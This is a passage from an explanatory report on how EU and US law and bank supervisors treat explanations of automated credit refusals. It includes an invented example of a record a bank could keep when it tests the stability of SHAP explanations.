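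Article 86 comes closest to a right to reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a copy of the 2024 text, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A list of SHAP scores might help explain the main elements, but it would not explain the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could have overruled the model. Under paragraph 3, in the copy from the German data protection firm DATUREX, the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

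Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including Articles 11, 13 and 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, an independent guide, puts these delays at 16 and 12 months respectively. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is among the remedies in a separate chapter, so the delay to the high-risk obligations doesn't by itself determine when that right starts.

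Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail about explanations, but they are also late. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites this delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle how much explanation this required. The Court did so in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which arose after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

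The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that telling her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

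The ruling doesn't require or forbid SHAP, but SHAP scores are a poor match for the Court's suggestion. In the three-feature example, feature A had a Shapley value of 0.292, while replacing A with background values lowered the predicted risk by 0.40. Someone who asks what would have happened with a different A needs the result of running the model with A changed, as in the second calculation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

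For decades, US law has required lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the explanation must be specific and give the principal reasons for the refusal. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Alice's two SHAP runs had no top-three features in common, so a letter based on either run would have left out the other run's top three.

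A letter may list "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Because she never sees the feature scores, small changes in them can harm her only if they change which features are listed. For these letters, top-k overlap is a more useful measure of stability than Euclidean distance.

The interpretation doesn't require any one method for choosing the reasons. It gives two examples for credit scoring systems and accepts any other method with substantially similar results. Both examples look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. In the first, the average comes from applicants who only just passed. In the second, it comes from all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 165 and an applicant scores 115:

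| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 20 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 30 | 45 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
| Loan duration | 25 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit history | 40 | 45 | 60 | 5 | 20 |

A letter that gives two reasons would list savings and income under the first method, and income and credit history under the second. Both are acceptable. For a scorecard like this, SHAP values are the same shortfalls with a minus sign, provided the background is the corresponding group of applicants. The regulation therefore permits two different backgrounds, so even a fully readable model with no sampling noise can yield two lawful lists of reasons.

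A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so it is harder to decide whether a method's results are "substantially similar" to those of the methods described in the interpretation. The interpretation includes no stability test that would help.

It does restrict which part of the decision process the reasons can come from. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. In either case, a SHAP explanation of the scoring model could be perfectly stable and still give the wrong reasons.

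The order of factors can also matter under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a lender that relied on a credit score from a credit report to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, generally no more than four. Under the law's definition, quoted in a CFPB circular in the Federal Register (2024), these factors are listed in order of importance. A lender or credit bureau that used SHAP to produce this list would need it to reliably identify both the factors and their order. Disclosing the key factors doesn't replace the statement of reasons under Regulation B.

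For a few years, the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote called post-hoc explanations approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

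Circular 2023-03 added that a lender can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

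The practical effect is limited because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The duty to give specific, accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and its official interpretation. But these circulars no longer give lenders current CFPB guidance to validate post-hoc explanations. Regulation B also changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the statement of reasons.

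### Supervision of banks' models

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a model works and whether the bank understands its limits. Their main US guidance on this was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

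SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, including the kinds of credit model discussed here, but excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

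SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. The bank assesses whether the model's design is sound, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitors it as conditions change. The guidance mentions interpretability once, in the first part, where it says that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may work better when it isn't practical to evaluate a model's theory. It does not specify which measures to use, how often to repeat them or how closely the results should agree.

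The guidance is just as general about documentation. Adequate records help a bank maintain continuity, track recommendations and exceptions, and correct problems. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models with enough information to understand the risks. The guidance does not call for a record of individual explanations.

A bank could reasonably apply the guidance to its explanation software as well. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits this definition, since it estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample. The bank would then need to test the software's reliability and limits, and rerunning it would be an obvious first test. This also applies to software from an outside supplier, because the guidance expects banks to validate such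 products even when they can't see the code.

### An example of a record

The rules don't prescribe a format, so here is an invented example of a record a bank could keep. The bank used a neural network to refuse an applicant and KernelSHAP to explain the refusal.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 3 November 2026, with a predicted risk of 0.62 and a limit of 0.40 |
| Model | Credit network 3.2, with a checksum that changes if anyone alters the file |
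| Software | SHAP package 0.48.0, with the versions of all other libraries |
| Scores | Shapley values for the predicted probability, with the marginal value function and all 16 features |
| Background data | 100 rows per run, drawn at random from 50,000 training rows and saved |
| Average output | 0.27 over all the background rows |
| Sample count | 2,048 coalitions per run, drawn in complementary pairs |
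| Seeds | 1 to 20, which the bank fixed before the application arrived |
| Number of runs | 20, all included in the results |

The SHAP scores must add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.62 and 0.27. These are the five largest:

| Feature | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Lead over the next feature | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
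| Credit history | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Loan duration | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Income | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Existing loans | 0.024 | 0.011 | | |

To find the standard error of a lead, the bank calculates the lead in each run, takes the standard deviation of the 20 results and divides it by $\sqrt{20}$. For savings, this gives $0.018/\sqrt{20}=0.004$. With 20 runs, a lead must be at least 2.1 standard errors, or a little over 0.008, to pass a test at the 5% level. The leads of savings and credit history pass easily, so their ranks are secure. Loan duration's lead over income does not pass, so the order of those two is uncertain. The top four are still secure as a set, because income is well ahead of existing loans.

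The bank can send the applicant these four reasons, as long as it doesn't imply that loan duration mattered more than income. If the order had to be right, the bank would need about 140 runs just for a lead of 0.003 to reach the 5% threshold.

A single run would have been much less reliable. If the scores follow normal distributions, one run would rank existing loans ahead of income about 11% of the time and put loan duration and income in the wrong order about 43% of the time. The 20 runs take about four million model evaluations, so a bank might reserve this procedure for disputed decisions and a sample of other decisions.

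The bank drew new background rows for each run, so the standard deviations also include noise from that sampling, and the average scores are based on 2,000 rows.

If the entries are honest, a reviewer who has only the document can conclude that the four reasons are not an accident of sampling. She has to trust that the scores came from the model that made the decision and that the bank didn't discard any runs. If she also gets the model and the training data, she can check by rerunning the explanation. Her results may not match exactly, because the seed in KernelSHAP doesn't control every random step. But the average score for savings in a fresh set of 20 runs should be within about 0.008 of 0.110 roughly 95% of the time. The bank would need to explain a much larger difference.

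She can't conclude that another background would have given the same reasons. If the bank had compared the applicant only with people it had approved, and their average risk was 0.12, the scores would have added up to 0.50 instead of 0.35, and the extra 0.15 might have gone mostly to income. The 20 runs also don't show whether LIME would give the same reasons, or whether the reasons would change the next time the bank retrains the model.

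The record also doesn't show the applicant how to get approved. Savings are listed first, but if the bank reran the model with her savings raised from 300 to 2,000, the predicted risk might fall only to 0.55, and she would still be refused. A bank that wants the record to be useful to her should include the results of a few such tests, which also come closer to the information the Court of Justice suggested.

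Finally, a record of one refusal reveals very little about discrimination. For that, the reviewer would need the decisions and outcomes for many applicants.
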